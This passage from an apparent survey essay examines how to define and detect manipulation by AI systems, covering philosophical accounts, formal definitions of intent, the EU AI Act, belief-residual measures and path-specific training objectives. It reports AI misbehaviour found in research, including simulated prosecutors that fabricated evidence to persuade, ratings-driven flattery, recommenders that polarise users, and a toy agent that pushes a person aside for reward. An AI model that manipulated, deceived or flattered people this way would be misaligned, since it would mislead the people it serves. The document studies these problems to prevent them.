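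So pressure can show up as a change in the consequences a person expects from a choice, which makes it easier to measure than trickery. The investigator still has to separate imposing a bad consequence from reporting one. An honest doctor who explains that the untreated disease can kill also makes refusal look worse, but the danger was there before he spoke. Plenty of imposed consequences are unobjectionable, such as a clinic's fee for cancelling an appointment late, and the size of the consequence is not what distinguishes the clinic from the brother.

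The penalties in most everyday pressure are also feelings. Mike makes Janice feel guilty about going to New York, so measuring the penalty means deciding whether he created the guilt or pointed out a good reason for it. Charm is harder to count as pressure, unless disappointing a pleasant person is a penalty. Kenton and colleagues list threatening to stop talking to the user as one manipulative tactic for an AI system. That threat would matter very little to someone who wants help with a spreadsheet and a great deal to someone with nobody else to talk to, so we can't tell from the message alone how much pressure it applies.

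Noggle doubts that changing people's options is manipulation. He compares it to herding cattle, and says manipulation is more like riding a horse. If he is right, a measure of changes to people's options detects a different wrong, though a designer would probably still want to detect it.

### Influence that doesn't care about reasons

Klenk thinks philosophers have focused too much on what manipulators intend and should look at what they neglect. On his 2021 definition, someone manipulates a person if he aims to get her to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether the method reveals to her any reasons she may have to do so. Mark wants his lunch eaten, Mike wants his daughter at home, and each uses whatever method works. As a test, Klenk suggests asking whether the influencer would have chosen the same method even if it had not revealed her reasons. Carroll and colleagues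 attribute a similar view to Marcia Baron, that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it.

This describes a system trained only to get results remarkably well. Let $q(m)$ be the chance that message $m$ makes the patient agree, and let $r(m)$ be 1 if the message reveals her reasons to her and 0 if it doesn't. A system that maximises agreement chooses

$$m^* = \arg\max_m\ q(m)$$

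and $r$ appears nowhere in the formula. Change which messages reveal reasons, leave their success rates alone, and the system makes the same choice. By Klenk's definition it is careless even when the most effective message happens to be an honest argument. Wei and colleagues' simulated prosecutors, which invented more evidence as training made them more persuasive, fit this description.

In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk replaces the influencer's intention with the *function* of the influence, the purpose that explains its form. YouTube's "watch next" system has the function of keeping people watching, whether or not anyone at the company intended its effect on a particular viewer. That function does not include checking whether an extremist video gives the viewer any reason to watch it. Klenk now calls this the *indifference* view, because "careless" suggested laziness, and many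 manipulators plan carefully.

A designer could make the system less indifferent to reasons by adding a bonus $\lambda\, r(m)$ to its reward. Suppose the argument works on 70% of patients, the scare works on 75%, and $\lambda$ is 0.10. The system chooses the argument, which scores 0.80. Without its reasons the argument would score only 0.70 and lose to the scare, so the system passes Klenk's test. But if the scare works on only 60%, the argument wins with or without its reasons, and the system fails the test even though the weight it gives to reasons hasn't changed. Klenk treats manipulation as a yes-or-no matter, but indifference comes in degrees. The value of $\lambda$ seems a better measure, since it is the amount of effectiveness the system will give up to reveal reasons. An investigator could estimate it by offering the system pairs of messages and varying how well they work.

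An obvious objection is that the definition covers far too much. Klenk admits that it makes many sales manipulative, since sellers rarely choose their methods in order to reveal buyers' reasons. He replies that manipulation isn't always wrong, and that parents often manipulate small children without doing anything wrong. That is consistent, but the designer still has to find out which manipulation is objectionable. In 2021 he also suggested that machines unable to understand causes, let alone reasons, might be unable to influence people without manipulating them. This is hard to maintain about language models that can set out the case for and against an operation. By 2024 he listed the risk of classifying too much generative AI as manipulative among the unsolved problems.

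Judging an influence by what the influencer would have done in other circumstances also has an odd result. Klenk says that a marketer whose poster lists the real benefits of a medicine need not be manipulating anyone, even if she doesn't care about the readers' goals. But if she would have used a picture of a puppy had that sold more medicine, she is a manipulator by his test, while a colleague who put up the identical poster to inform people is not. Readers of her poster have no more to complain about than readers of her colleague's. Klenk can accept this, because his account is about *acting* manipulatively and he says it leaves open what it is to *be* manipulated. A company checking its own system may care most about whether the system acts manipulatively, while users may care most about whether they are manipulated.

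### What it takes to intend something

Words such as "aim" and "try" need a definition before anyone can apply them to a machine. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) provide one in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They describe an agent by the probabilities it gives to the possible consequences of its actions and by how much it values each consequence. The agent performs an action intentionally if it has at least one other option and expects no other option to turn out better.

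It is harder to say which *outcomes* the agent intends. Roughly, it intends to affect an outcome if it would not have bothered to act had the outcome been settled anyway. More exactly, let $a$ be the action, $\text{REF}(a)$ the alternatives to compare it with, and $u$ the value of the result to the agent. The agent intends to affect an outcome if the outcome belongs to some set $O$ that meets two conditions. The first is

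$$\mathbb{E}[u(a)] \ \le\ \max_{a' \in \text{REF}(a)} \mathbb{E}\big[u(a' \text{ with } O \text{ fixed as } a \text{ would leave it})\big]$$

which means that some alternative would have been at least as good if the outcomes in $O$ had turned out as $a$ makes them. The second is that no smaller part of $O$ already has this property, which keeps irrelevant outcomes off the list.

Suppose the doctor who scares the patient values her signature at 10 and subtracts 1 for the effort of the conversation. His alternative is to say nothing. The scare is worth 9 to him and silence 0. If she were going to sign anyway, silence would be worth 10, so he intends the signature. If she were going to be terrified anyway, she would also sign, and silence would again be worth 10, so he intends the terror as well. Suppose the terror also makes her lose a week's sleep, which has no effect on whether she signs.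 If she were going to lose the sleep anyway, silence would still be worth 0, so he doesn't intend the lost sleep.

Whether he intends the fear to be *excessive* depends on how someone draws up the model. He does if "excessive fear" is one variable, but not if the excess is a separate consequence of the fear, like the lost sleep. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same thing in a version of the trolley problem, in which someone diverts a runaway trolley so that it hits one man and stops before killing five others. The person who diverts it intends the man's death if the model treats the collision and the death as a single variable, but intends only the collision if they are separate variables. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model. This is awkward for the trickery account, because Klenk finds it unclear whether Noggle's manipulator must aim at a faulty mental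 state as such, or only at a particular state that happens to be faulty.

The choice of alternatives matters too. Suppose an honest explanation would also have won the signature, but the effort would have reduced its value to the doctor by 2, leaving it worth 8 to him and the scare 9. If the honest explanation is the only alternative in the comparison, holding the signature or the terror fixed doesn't close the gap, and the doctor counts as intending only to save himself some trouble. That is a strange conclusion about someone who has terrified a patient, although Klenk might call it a fair description of a manipulator. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing an action with both the default and what society considers the moral choice. With silence back in the comparison, the doctor again counts as intending the terror.

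A further definition separates intending to affect an outcome from intending the result that occurs. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but he doesn't intend her death, even if she dies. An agent intends a particular result only if it thinks that result possible and expects no other possible result to be better.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) draws on criminal law to define direct intent. An agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that its action could cause it, and aimed at it. The aim can be explicit, or it can be implicit if the agent passed over an alternative that it expected to be less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends the implicit version with the example of someone who fires a loaded gun at a person's head and then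 denies meaning any harm. Taken literally, though, this version is too broad, because it counts foreseen side effects as intended. If an honest doctor talks to his patient about death, foreseeing that this may upset her and that silence would upset her less, he "directly intends" to upset her. The definition would also count surgeons as intending the deaths they risk by operating.

Ashton's treatment of side effects is more useful here. In law, someone *obliquely* intends a result that isn't his purpose if he knows it is almost certain to follow. The standard example is a man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money and doesn't care whether the passengers die. He obliquely intends their deaths even if the bomb might fail, because they are almost certain to die if his plan works. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton adds this idea to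 Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework. This settles the question about the scare, because the doctor knows the fear will be excessive and so intends the excess at least obliquely, however we define the variables.

The honest doctor also intends to change his patient's mind, so intent alone doesn't mark manipulation. But intended outcomes can distinguish people who use the same words. Suppose a fifth doctor repeats the honest doctor's argument exactly, because he plans to burgle the patient's house while she is in hospital. Unlike the honest doctor, he intends the house to be empty. Gorin gives a similar example, in which James uses sound arguments to bring about his cousin's death.

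### Benefit instead of intent

Kenton and colleagues avoid intent altogether. They call a language system's communication manipulative if a person registers it and responds in a way that benefits the system, and the response has at least one of these causes:

- the communication bypassed her rational deliberation;
- she adopted a faulty mental state;
- she was under pressure, facing a cost from the system for not doing what it said.

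A response benefits the system if it raises its reward or lowers its *loss*, the number that training tries to reduce. Philosophers don't usually require a benefit, because it is often unclear what benefits a human manipulator. Kenton and colleagues include it to separate errors, which can happen for many reasons, from behavior that the training objective encourages. A designer may be able to remove that behavior by changing the objective.

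The table applies the accounts to the four afternoons and the burglar, on the assumption that the first two doctors are sincere. In the last row, an AI system replaces the doctor and receives a reward when the patient signs.

| | Lesson | Argument | Frame | Scare | Burglar's sound argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trickery | No | No | Only if he thinks the wording will mislead her | Yes | Only because he hides his plan |
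| Pressure | No | No | No | Arguably, if refusing means living with the dread he caused | No |
| Carelessness | No | No | Yes, if he chose it only because it works | Yes | Yes, if he would have used anything that worked |
| Kenton and colleagues | No | No | Yes, if it bypasses her deliberation | Yes | Only if her ignorance of the plan is a faulty state |

Counting influence as manipulation if it meets any one of three accounts closes many gaps, but it also brings in the false positives of all three. Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition covers jokes that work by briefly making someone believe something false, and stories with unexpected twists. They would rather flag harmless cases than miss harmful ones. This makes sense for a warning that prompts someone to investigate, but less sense for a penalty in training, which would teach the system to avoid such jokes and stories.

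### Looking for a plan in a trained system

An example from Carroll and colleagues gives a good reason to require intent after all. A system tries random actions while it learns, and by chance does something covert and harmful of a kind that its objective rewards. It meets the benefit condition, but it seems to have manipulated someone only by accident, since it doesn't do this consistently.

Intent is difficult to establish, however, because both formal definitions rely on what the agent expects and values, and a trained network's expectations aren't labelled. Ashton is fairly optimistic because investigators can inspect an algorithm, whereas jurors, as an English judge once reminded them, can't take off the top of a man's head to see his intentions. But some reinforcement learners are *model-free*, so they learn which actions lead to reward without explicitly predicting what the actions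 will do. Ashton argues that they still plan implicitly, because the rewards they expect carry information about later states. Even if they do, an investigator will find no explicit forecast that the patient would panic.

The alternative is to test behaviour. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in a way that lets researchers do this with both reinforcement learners and language agents. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's idea also suggests guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the system still acts. For example, if a chatbot trained on users' ratings flatters people, researchers could tell it that a user's rating is already fixed at the maximum. If it believes this and stops flattering her, it was probably doing so for the rating. If it continues, the flattery may be a habit that training rewarded so often that it no longer depends on any expectation about ratings. The chatbot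 would then not intend to raise its rating, but the flattery would still have that function in Klenk's later sense, because the ratings explain why it flatters.

Imitation is harder to classify. Language models learn from novels and internet posts, which contain plenty of guilt trips, and Carroll and colleagues point out that a model can reproduce these in response to a suitable prompt. The reader then feels just as guilty as if someone had planned it. But a model trained only to predict text may have no plan to make the reader feel guilty, and so fail Noggle's condition. Its training gives its words the function of resembling human writing rather than influencing anyone, so it may fail Klenk's as well. Its loss depends on how well it predicted the next word, not on what a reader does later, so the reader's response doesn't benefit it in the sense Kenton and colleagues intend. Carroll and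 colleagues conclude that an investigator must look at the training data as well as the objective.

### "Objective or effect" in the EU's AI Act

Lawmakers have the same choice between purposes and results, and the European Union's AI Act covers both. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) examines Article 5 of the draft that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. The article bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" only if the technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The final Act, adopted in 2024, keeps this combination of technique, objective or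 effect, and harm.

Because a distorting effect is enough, nobody has to prove that distortion was the goal. But the word "purposefully" means the technique must still be used on purpose. A chatbot that had learned guilt trips from novels could cause the distortion without any purpose, and the draft's wording doesn't settle whether the ban would apply to it.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman object that the draft Act does not define its central terms. They propose to identify purposeful manipulation by incentive, intent and covertness, using Ashton's conditions for intent, but they concede that guilt trips can manipulate without being covert. They also want the Act to protect preferences as well as behaviour, since a system could change what someone wants long before she acts on it. Their definition of an informed decision is less helpful. It requires that the person understands the decision, has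 accurate information, knows how the AI system is influencing her, and is free from manipulation. Because of the last condition, we must already know what manipulation is before we can show that a technique is manipulative because it impairs informed decisions.

If an AI system again takes the doctor's place, the lesson and the argument are lawful under the draft because neither uses a forbidden technique. The scare probably uses one, but if the operation suits the patient and goes well, she suffers no significant harm and the ban doesn't apply. Saying the same words to a patient whom the operation is likely to injure would be illegal. Requiring harm makes the rule a poor measure of manipulation, though it may be a sensible limit for a law with heavy penalties. Like the natural-change baseline, the rule also misses a harmful scare if the patient would have chosen the operation by evening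 anyway.

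## Comparing the change with what the information alone would do

A doctor can hardly tell a patient anything useful without changing what she thinks. Perhaps a system's designer should therefore subtract the change that the information alone would cause, and penalise only the rest. The system could then teach and argue freely. Applying this test to the doctor would require knowing what he told the patient and what a sensible person would have concluded from it, but not what he intended.

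### What the facts leave over

Let $p_0$ be the hearer's belief before the conversation, $p_1$ her belief after it, and $x$ the information that the speaker conveyed. Choose some reasoner as a standard, and let $B(p_0, x)$ be the belief that this reasoner would reach from the same starting point with the same information. The *residual* is the difference:

$$\text{residual} = p_1 - B(p_0, x)$$

The obvious reasoner to start with is a Bayesian who believes what she is told. Suppose the survival tables, and the evidence in the honest argument, would take her from 0.30 to 0.80. Suppose also the survival rate in the frame would take her to 0.50 in either wording, and the few facts in the scare would take her to 0.40.

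| | Patient's new belief | Where the information alone leads | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Argument | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Frame | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Scare | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Most people would probably rank the four afternoons in this order, and no measure based on the patient's beliefs alone could produce it. But the residual doesn't yet penalize lying. If a doctor invents an impressive survival rate, a Bayesian who believes him moves just as far as the patient does, and the residual is zero. The designer can fix this by counting only true statements as information. The Bayesian then stays at 0.30 and the liar's residual is 0.50, but a doctor who sincerely quotes a wrong figure gets the same residual.

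### Asking a committee of copies

In 2017, a contributor to an online forum about AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, suggested a more ambitious version. The contributor wanted a definition of manipulation that designers could use to tell an AI system not to manipulate its developers, or to give manipulation special weight in an impact measure. Penalising every effect on how a person would behave would reward the system for saying nothing, so the contributor proposed comparing the effect of the system's action with the effect of a statement.

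The reasoner in this proposal is *HCH*, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". The patient is given an imaginary machine that answers any question exactly as she would answer it with the machine's help. This lets her consult a simulated copy of herself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. She might ask one copy to work through the survival tables and another to consider whether her fear is reasonable, and then make up her own mind. Nobody could build HCH exactly; it is an ideal meant to define a person's enlightened judgement precisely.

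Let $a$ be something the system does, $x$ a statement, and $q$ a question drawn from a wide range of questions. The action has little influence beyond conveying $x$ if

$$\text{HCH}(q)\,|\,a \ \approx\ \text{HCH}(x, q)\,|\,\text{null}$$

The left side is HCH's answer after the system has acted on the real person. The right side is HCH's answer if the system does nothing and the question comes with $x$ attached. If the two sides agree across the whole range of questions, the action has changed the person's considered judgement only as much as reading $x$ would have.

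Unlike the simple residual, this measure compares HCH with HCH and leaves out the patient's actual belief. This helps with teaching, because a student who needs a good teacher to see why a theorem is true could probably find the proof herself with unlimited copies of herself, so the two sides would agree. It is less helpful with the scare. If the frightened patient's copies would calm her down, the two sides agree and the measure doesn't flag the scare, even though the real patient had no copies and signed the form that afternoon. The contributor chose HCH to protect people's long-term, considered preferences, which makes more sense if the worry is a system that slowly corrupts its developers' values than if it is a rushed signature.

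### When an argument would have worked too

The contributor admitted that $x$ may be manipulative. If $x$ is the doctor's frightening speech word for word, it may frighten HCH as well, in which case the two sides match. If $x$ contains only the facts in the speech, somebody has to decide which parts were facts and which were there to frighten her. The proposal aimed only to limit manipulation to the kinds that a written message can carry, which would at least rule out drugging someone or keeping her awake for three days.

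One commenter asked where $x$ was supposed to come from. If any statement will do, an action passes whenever some statement would have had the same effect. Threatening you with a gun would pass if an argument could have left you in the same state. The scare would also pass, because the survival tables would have taken the patient to 0.80, even though her doctor never showed them to her. The commenter suggested requiring $x$ to be a reasonable equivalent of the action, but nobody in the discussion worked out what that would mean.

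Even if $x$ had to be what the speaker actually conveyed, the comparison would miss some threats, because a sincere threat is accurate information. The patient who gives in to her brother's threat reasons well from it, so there is no residual. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) models this kind of influence, in which a player truthfully reveals her own future actions and so narrows the outcomes her opponent has to consider.

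Like threats, rational persuasion can be objectionable even when the residual is zero. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, argue that it can be wrong unless something outweighs the wrong, and that online platforms are especially conducive to such wrongful persuasion.

The forum discussion raised further problems with HCH. A manipulative action might barely change someone's answers but greatly change what happens when people act on them. A system might also take over people's resources and coerce them into giving the answers they would have given anyway. Impact would then be more like the sum of all the changes a person goes through than the difference between her starting and final states, although such a sum also penalises good teaching. One reply suggested including questions about whether the person approves of what the system is doing, which would help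 unless the system could manipulate those answers too.

A more basic objection was that a system able to work out HCH's answers could simply ask HCH what to do. The contributor hoped it would be easier to show that a plan affects someone only through certain information than to work out what HCH would say, but had no strong argument for this.

### Three studies out of ten

So far $x$ has been either the truth or a lie. Suppose instead that ten studies bear on whether the operation is right for the patient. Five of them double the odds and five halve them, so anyone who reads all ten ends up back at 0.30. Her doctor shows her three of the favourable studies and describes each one accurately. If she treats them as a fair sample, her odds become

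$$\frac{3}{7} \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = \frac{24}{7}$$

and her belief rises to 24/31, or about 0.77. A trusting Bayesian would do exactly the same, so against that standard the residual is zero. Against a reasoner who has read all ten studies, it is 0.47.

An intermediate reasoner sees only the three studies but allows for how the doctor chose them. Say she knows that he had ten and would show three favourable ones if he could. She then learns only that at least three of the ten were favourable. Suppose each study has a two in three chance of being favourable if the operation is right for her and a one in three chance if it isn't, so that each result doubles or halves the odds. The chance of at least three favourable results is then 99.7% if the operation is right for her and 70.1% if it isn't. Her odds rise by a factor of only 1.42, which takes her probability to 0.38. The patient's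 residual against this standard is about 0.4. If the doctor had fifty studies to choose from, three favourable ones would be almost certain either way, and she would stay at 0.30.

The choice of reasoner can even determine whether the evidence raises or lowers belief. If the doctor shows only two favourable studies, a trusting Bayesian's belief rises to 0.63. The suspicious reasoner infers that he had only two and that the other eight were unfavourable, so her belief falls below 0.01. People sometimes reason like the suspicious reasoner. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) describes a game in which a speaker has to show one of five sticks and may want the listener to think that the sticks are long. Showing weak evidence backfired only with participants who expected the speaker to show the strongest evidence available.

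Most people seem to allow for selection, but not enough. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (2026), Farina, Fréchette and colleagues had 414 students play a game with an urn that was equally likely to be red or yellow. A sender saw the colour and some lettered balls drawn from the urn, and could show the receiver one or three of them. Balls marked A made up 45% of the red urn and 10% of the yellow one. The sender earned more when the receiver thought red was more probable, and the receiver earned more by being accurate. Receivers who saw a single A put the probability of red at 0.82 on average if it was the only ball drawn, but at 0.64 if the sender had picked it from fifty.

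Farina and colleagues also compared receivers' guesses with the best possible guess given how senders actually behaved. The difference is a residual against the suspicious reasoner. Receivers who saw one ball picked from ten were about 12 points too optimistic on a 100-point scale, and those who saw three picked from fifty were about 11 points too high. A mixture of two kinds of receiver can explain the pattern, with some allowing for selection correctly and others naively taking the evidence at face value. The naive receivers are still Bayesian, but they are wrong about what the sender is doing.

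Allowing for selection in the evidence may not be enough if the speaker also chooses which variables to discuss. In an example from *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026), people with business degrees earn more only because ability and social skills lead both to degrees and to high pay. A business school publishes accurate data on degrees, pay and work experience. Experience and degrees are unrelated overall, but they are related among people with the same pay. The only causal explanation involving just those three variables that fits this pattern is that experience and degrees both raise pay. An employee who rules out every alternative involving the variables she knows of will therefore wrongly conclude that degrees raise pay. To correct her, her employer has to reveal every common cause of degrees and pay, because if even one is missing, the two remain correlated and degrees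 still seem to raise pay. A reasoner who suspected that common causes were missing would not have been convinced, so the residual again depends on how suspicious the chosen reasoner is.

Economists who study *Bayesian persuasion* ask how a sender should design the evidence that a rational receiver will see. *Memory Manipulation* (2026) finds, as that literature would suggest, that manipulating which evidence a Bayesian recalls changes the spread of her beliefs but not their average. The average stays the same because she knows how the manipulation works. The patient who trusts her doctor lacks that knowledge, so manipulation can shift her average belief.

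### Leaving things out

Whether the doctor with ten studies has manipulated his patient isn't settled by the accuracy of what he told her. Suppose he sincerely believes that the operation is right for her and thinks the unfavourable studies are badly designed. He doesn't mention them because he is afraid she would take them seriously. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* calls this *rational manipulation* and gives it five conditions:

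- the persuader wants to convince the hearer of something;
- he thinks it is true and well supported;
- he knows some true information that she might take as strong evidence against it;
- he deliberately leaves this out, for fear that it would mislead her;
- she has no compelling reason to expect him to leave it out.

The paper argues that this usually wrongs the hearer, who would want to decide on all the evidence she considers relevant and hasn't agreed to let someone else filter it. The persuader can't easily ask for her agreement, because the method works best if she thinks she is hearing the whole case. Her new belief is also fragile, since she may well abandon it when she comes across the other studies.

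The condition about her expectations makes it hard to choose which reasoner to compare her with. If she has good reason to trust the doctor, the trusting Bayesian seems the fair standard for judging her reasoning. But against that standard the residual is zero, and this is the case in which the paper says he has manipulated her. Against the full record the residual is 0.47, but it would be the same for a defence lawyer, whom jurors expect to present one side and whose omissions the paper wouldn't call rational manipulation. A designer could use the full record only where hearers are entitled to expect a full account, and the paper treats doctors as an unclear case. Patients may expect a doctor to stick to the medical science, but a doctor who needs a patient's informed consent should also tell her what she would find relevant.

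Some omissions aren't manipulative. A speaker may run out of time after making his strongest points, and a teacher may leave out facts that would only confuse a small child. Lack of time becomes a weaker excuse as a conversation goes on, so it does little to excuse a chatbot that can always write more, although the reader may not want more.

Some people treat selecting evidence as a kind of deceit even when nobody has forbidden it. When Farina and colleagues let senders pick three balls from fifty, 17% showed the best balls if the urn was red but not if it was yellow. These senders earned about a fifth less than they would have by always showing the best. The tobacco industry, by contrast, funded its own research and published the results only when they supported its position, according to *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018).

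Reading the published studies one at a time wouldn't expose such a policy. Farina and colleagues point out that detecting selection requires either direct evidence of the sender's intent, such as an audit of how the sender chose what to disclose, or a pattern across many disclosures. An AI system that searches for documents before answering may be easier to audit than a company, because an investigator can compare the documents it found with the ones it mentioned. If the system learned the facts in training, there may be no list of documents to compare.

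### Honest teachers and ordinary listeners

People don't respond to evidence as a Bayesian would, even when the record is complete and honest. In Farina and colleagues' game, receivers were about 5 points too optimistic even when the sender had only one ball and showed it, so that no selection was possible. The error was roughly the same when the sender picked three balls from ten. A residual of 5 points could therefore come from an honest speaker or a selective one, although selection produced errors about twice as large in the other three versions of the game.

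A residual can also come from reasonable doubt. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, show that some apparently irrational updating is what one would expect from a Bayesian who isn't sure that her information is what it appears to be. Let $\sigma$ be the probability of the evidence if the source is as described, $\rho$ its probability if the source is something else, and $\tau$ her trust in the description. In place of $\sigma$ she uses

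$$\tau\sigma + (1-\tau)\rho$$

The earlier test is positive for 93% of the patients whom the operation suits and 10% of the others. A patient who trusts it raises her probability that the operation suits her from 0.30 to 0.80 after a positive result. Another patient thinks there is a 50% chance that the test is worthless and comes out positive half the time regardless. She therefore puts the probability of a positive result at 0.715 if the operation suits her and 0.30 if it doesn't, so she rises only to about 0.51. Her residual is −0.29 if the calculation assumes she trusts the test fully, and zero if it uses her own view of the test. An experiment that Noor and Yang cite found that 95% of participants behaved as though they were not completely confident in their information, so a Bayesian who fully trusts the information is a poor model of nearly everyone.

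A designer might therefore prefer a reasoner who responds as people typically do. Suppose patients who read the survival tables on their own reach only 0.50, because the tables are hard to follow, and a good teacher gets them to 0.80. Measured against the typical reader, the teacher has a residual of 0.30, so she is penalized for explaining well. The Bayesian standard correctly gives the teacher a residual of zero. But it also gives zero to a doctor who hands a patient the same tables, sees that she has reached only 0.50, and frightens her into moving to 0.80, because her fear exactly offsets her failure to follow the tables. To detect this, an investigator would have to separate the effect of the tables from the effect of the fear inside the patient's mind.

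Preferences raise a different difficulty because they have no likelihoods. A Bayesian can calculate how much a survival table should change her probability that the operation will work, but she cannot calculate how much a summer of concerts should change her liking for jazz. If the chosen reasoner keeps her values fixed and updates only her beliefs, someone who comes to love jazz by listening carefully has a large residual, and so does someone whom a cult has drugged into loving it. HCH needs no likelihoods, since one can ask it what it wants after reading $x$. But $x$ is a statement, and few people would come to love jazz by reading a description of it.

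*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* points out that true statements can also change what people want. The essay considers judging influence by what a person would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for reflection. A system would be giving counsel if it pushed her towards those conclusions, and manipulating her if it pushed her away from them. The essay describes this standard as worth considering but offers no way to train a system to aim for it. The standard also depends only on where she ends up, so it would count the scare as counsel if reflection would have led the patient to the same choice.

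## Tracing the causal path from message to belief

A doctor's survival tables might justify a belief of 0.80 but move his patient only from 0.30 to 0.50. If he then frightens her the rest of the way, comparing her final belief with the information shows nothing wrong. To detect the manipulation, an investigator would have to find out how much of the change came through her reasoning about the tables and how much through her fear. Statisticians have long asked the same kind of question about drugs and job discrimination, and some AI researchers have based training objectives on the statisticians' methods.

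### What a system gains by changing someone's mind

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of a decision problem. Its points are variables, and its arrows, which never form a loop, show which variables directly affect which others. One point stands for the agent's decision, one or more for the utility it is trying to maximise, and the rest for other relevant variables.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use these diagrams in *Agent Incentives* to work out which variables a system can gain by influencing. In one of their examples, a recommender chooses posts for a user and earns reward when she clicks. The posts affect her clicks both directly and through her opinions. The designers want the system to choose posts that suit her interests, but not to make her clicks easier to predict by polarising her.

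Suppose the system has chosen the best post, but only her opinions respond as though it had chosen a different one. If the expected number of clicks changes, the system has an *instrumental control incentive* over her opinions, because influencing them is a means to its reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive over a variable exactly when a directed path, one that follows the arrows forward, runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. Here the path is posts → opinions → clicks.

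A path shows only that the incentive is possible, since the arrows don't record how strong the effects are. Without a path there is no incentive, so a designer can rule out some incentives from the diagram alone, provided she has drawn the arrows correctly.

Suppose an AI system takes the doctor's place and earns a reward when the patient signs. The path is message → belief → signature, so the diagram allows an incentive to influence her belief. The diagram is the same whether the system teaches her or frightens her. Anyone who gains by persuading people has this incentive, so we learn little about manipulation by finding it.

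Everitt and colleagues also show how to remove the recommender's incentive to change the user's opinions. The designer trains a separate model to predict what the user would click, and rewards the system for predicted clicks. The system then gets no reward for changing her opinions, but is still rewarded for showing her posts she already likes. The model has to predict what she would click if earlier posts had not influenced her, and they suggest training it on posts offered one at a time.

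### Switching off one route

A more general method must measure the effect that travels along one route separately from the effect along another. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, shows how to define such an effect using the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for it, and the aspirin may affect the disease too. Pearl isolates the effect that runs through aspirin by imagining that each patient goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken if given it. He isolates the rest of the drug's effect by imagining that each patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it.

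A *path-specific effect* is the effect an action would have if only the chosen paths responded to it and the others behaved as they would have under some reference action. Let $a$ be the action and $a_0$ the reference. Let $Z$ be the variable whose route we want to switch off, $Z(a_0)$ the value it would have under the reference, and $U(a, z)$ the result of the action when $Z$ has the value $z$. The effect that does not run through $Z$ is

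$$U\big(a,\, Z(a_0)\big) - U\big(a_0,\, Z(a_0)\big)$$

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this into a way to train an agent. The designer picks out the delicate state, such as a person's political views, and has to assume that it is *stable*, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens if you press the right spots but stays shut if you fumble with it or use it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others push them in many directions.

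Next she chooses a default action, ideally what some trustworthy policy would do, and estimates how the delicate state would have developed under it. If she can't simulate that, she can use a rule for how the state usually changes, or keep the state fixed at its present value. Her estimate must not depend on what the agent does, even indirectly, because that would bring the incentive back.

Finally, she trains the agent on the reward it would have received if the delicate state had developed in the default way. This is the first term of the formula, and the second doesn't depend on the agent's choice. The agent can still change the real delicate state, but it gets no reward for doing so.

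Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the designer computes the reward as though the person were still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person has fallen in by accident, the agent does take the short way, because it can adapt to the fall even though it had no reason to cause it.

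### A recommender that gains nothing by changing tastes

Farquhar and colleagues then tested the method in an existing simulation of content recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Small neural networks chose articles and earned reward for clicks. Users who got good recommendations visited more often, and all users became more interested in the topics they saw. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replaced the least successful ones. Ordinarily, this favours networks that attract predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable.

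The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the recommender to influence users' loyalty, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. When they scored the networks to decide which to copy, they replaced the users' actual preferences with default ones. They tried three defaults: the starting preferences, the preferences that a random recommender would have produced, and the preferences given by a simple rule that slightly strengthens each user's liking for their favourite topic.

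Over 100 runs, all three defaults slowed the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy and no appreciable effect on loyalty. The random-recommender default did marginally better than the other two, but none stopped the drift. People in this simulation come to like what they see, so even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat. An accurate recommender changed them faster because it kept showing people the same topics. Removing the incentive to change preferences was not enough to protect them, because they were not stable.

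### When the belief is a single variable

Suppose a designer applies this method to the system that replaced the doctor, treating the patient's belief about the operation as the delicate state and silence as the default. The message affects her signature only through her belief. The designer computes the reward as though that belief had stayed at 0.30, so the lesson, the argument, the frame and the scare all earn the same reward as silence. The system no longer has an incentive to frighten her or to teach her.

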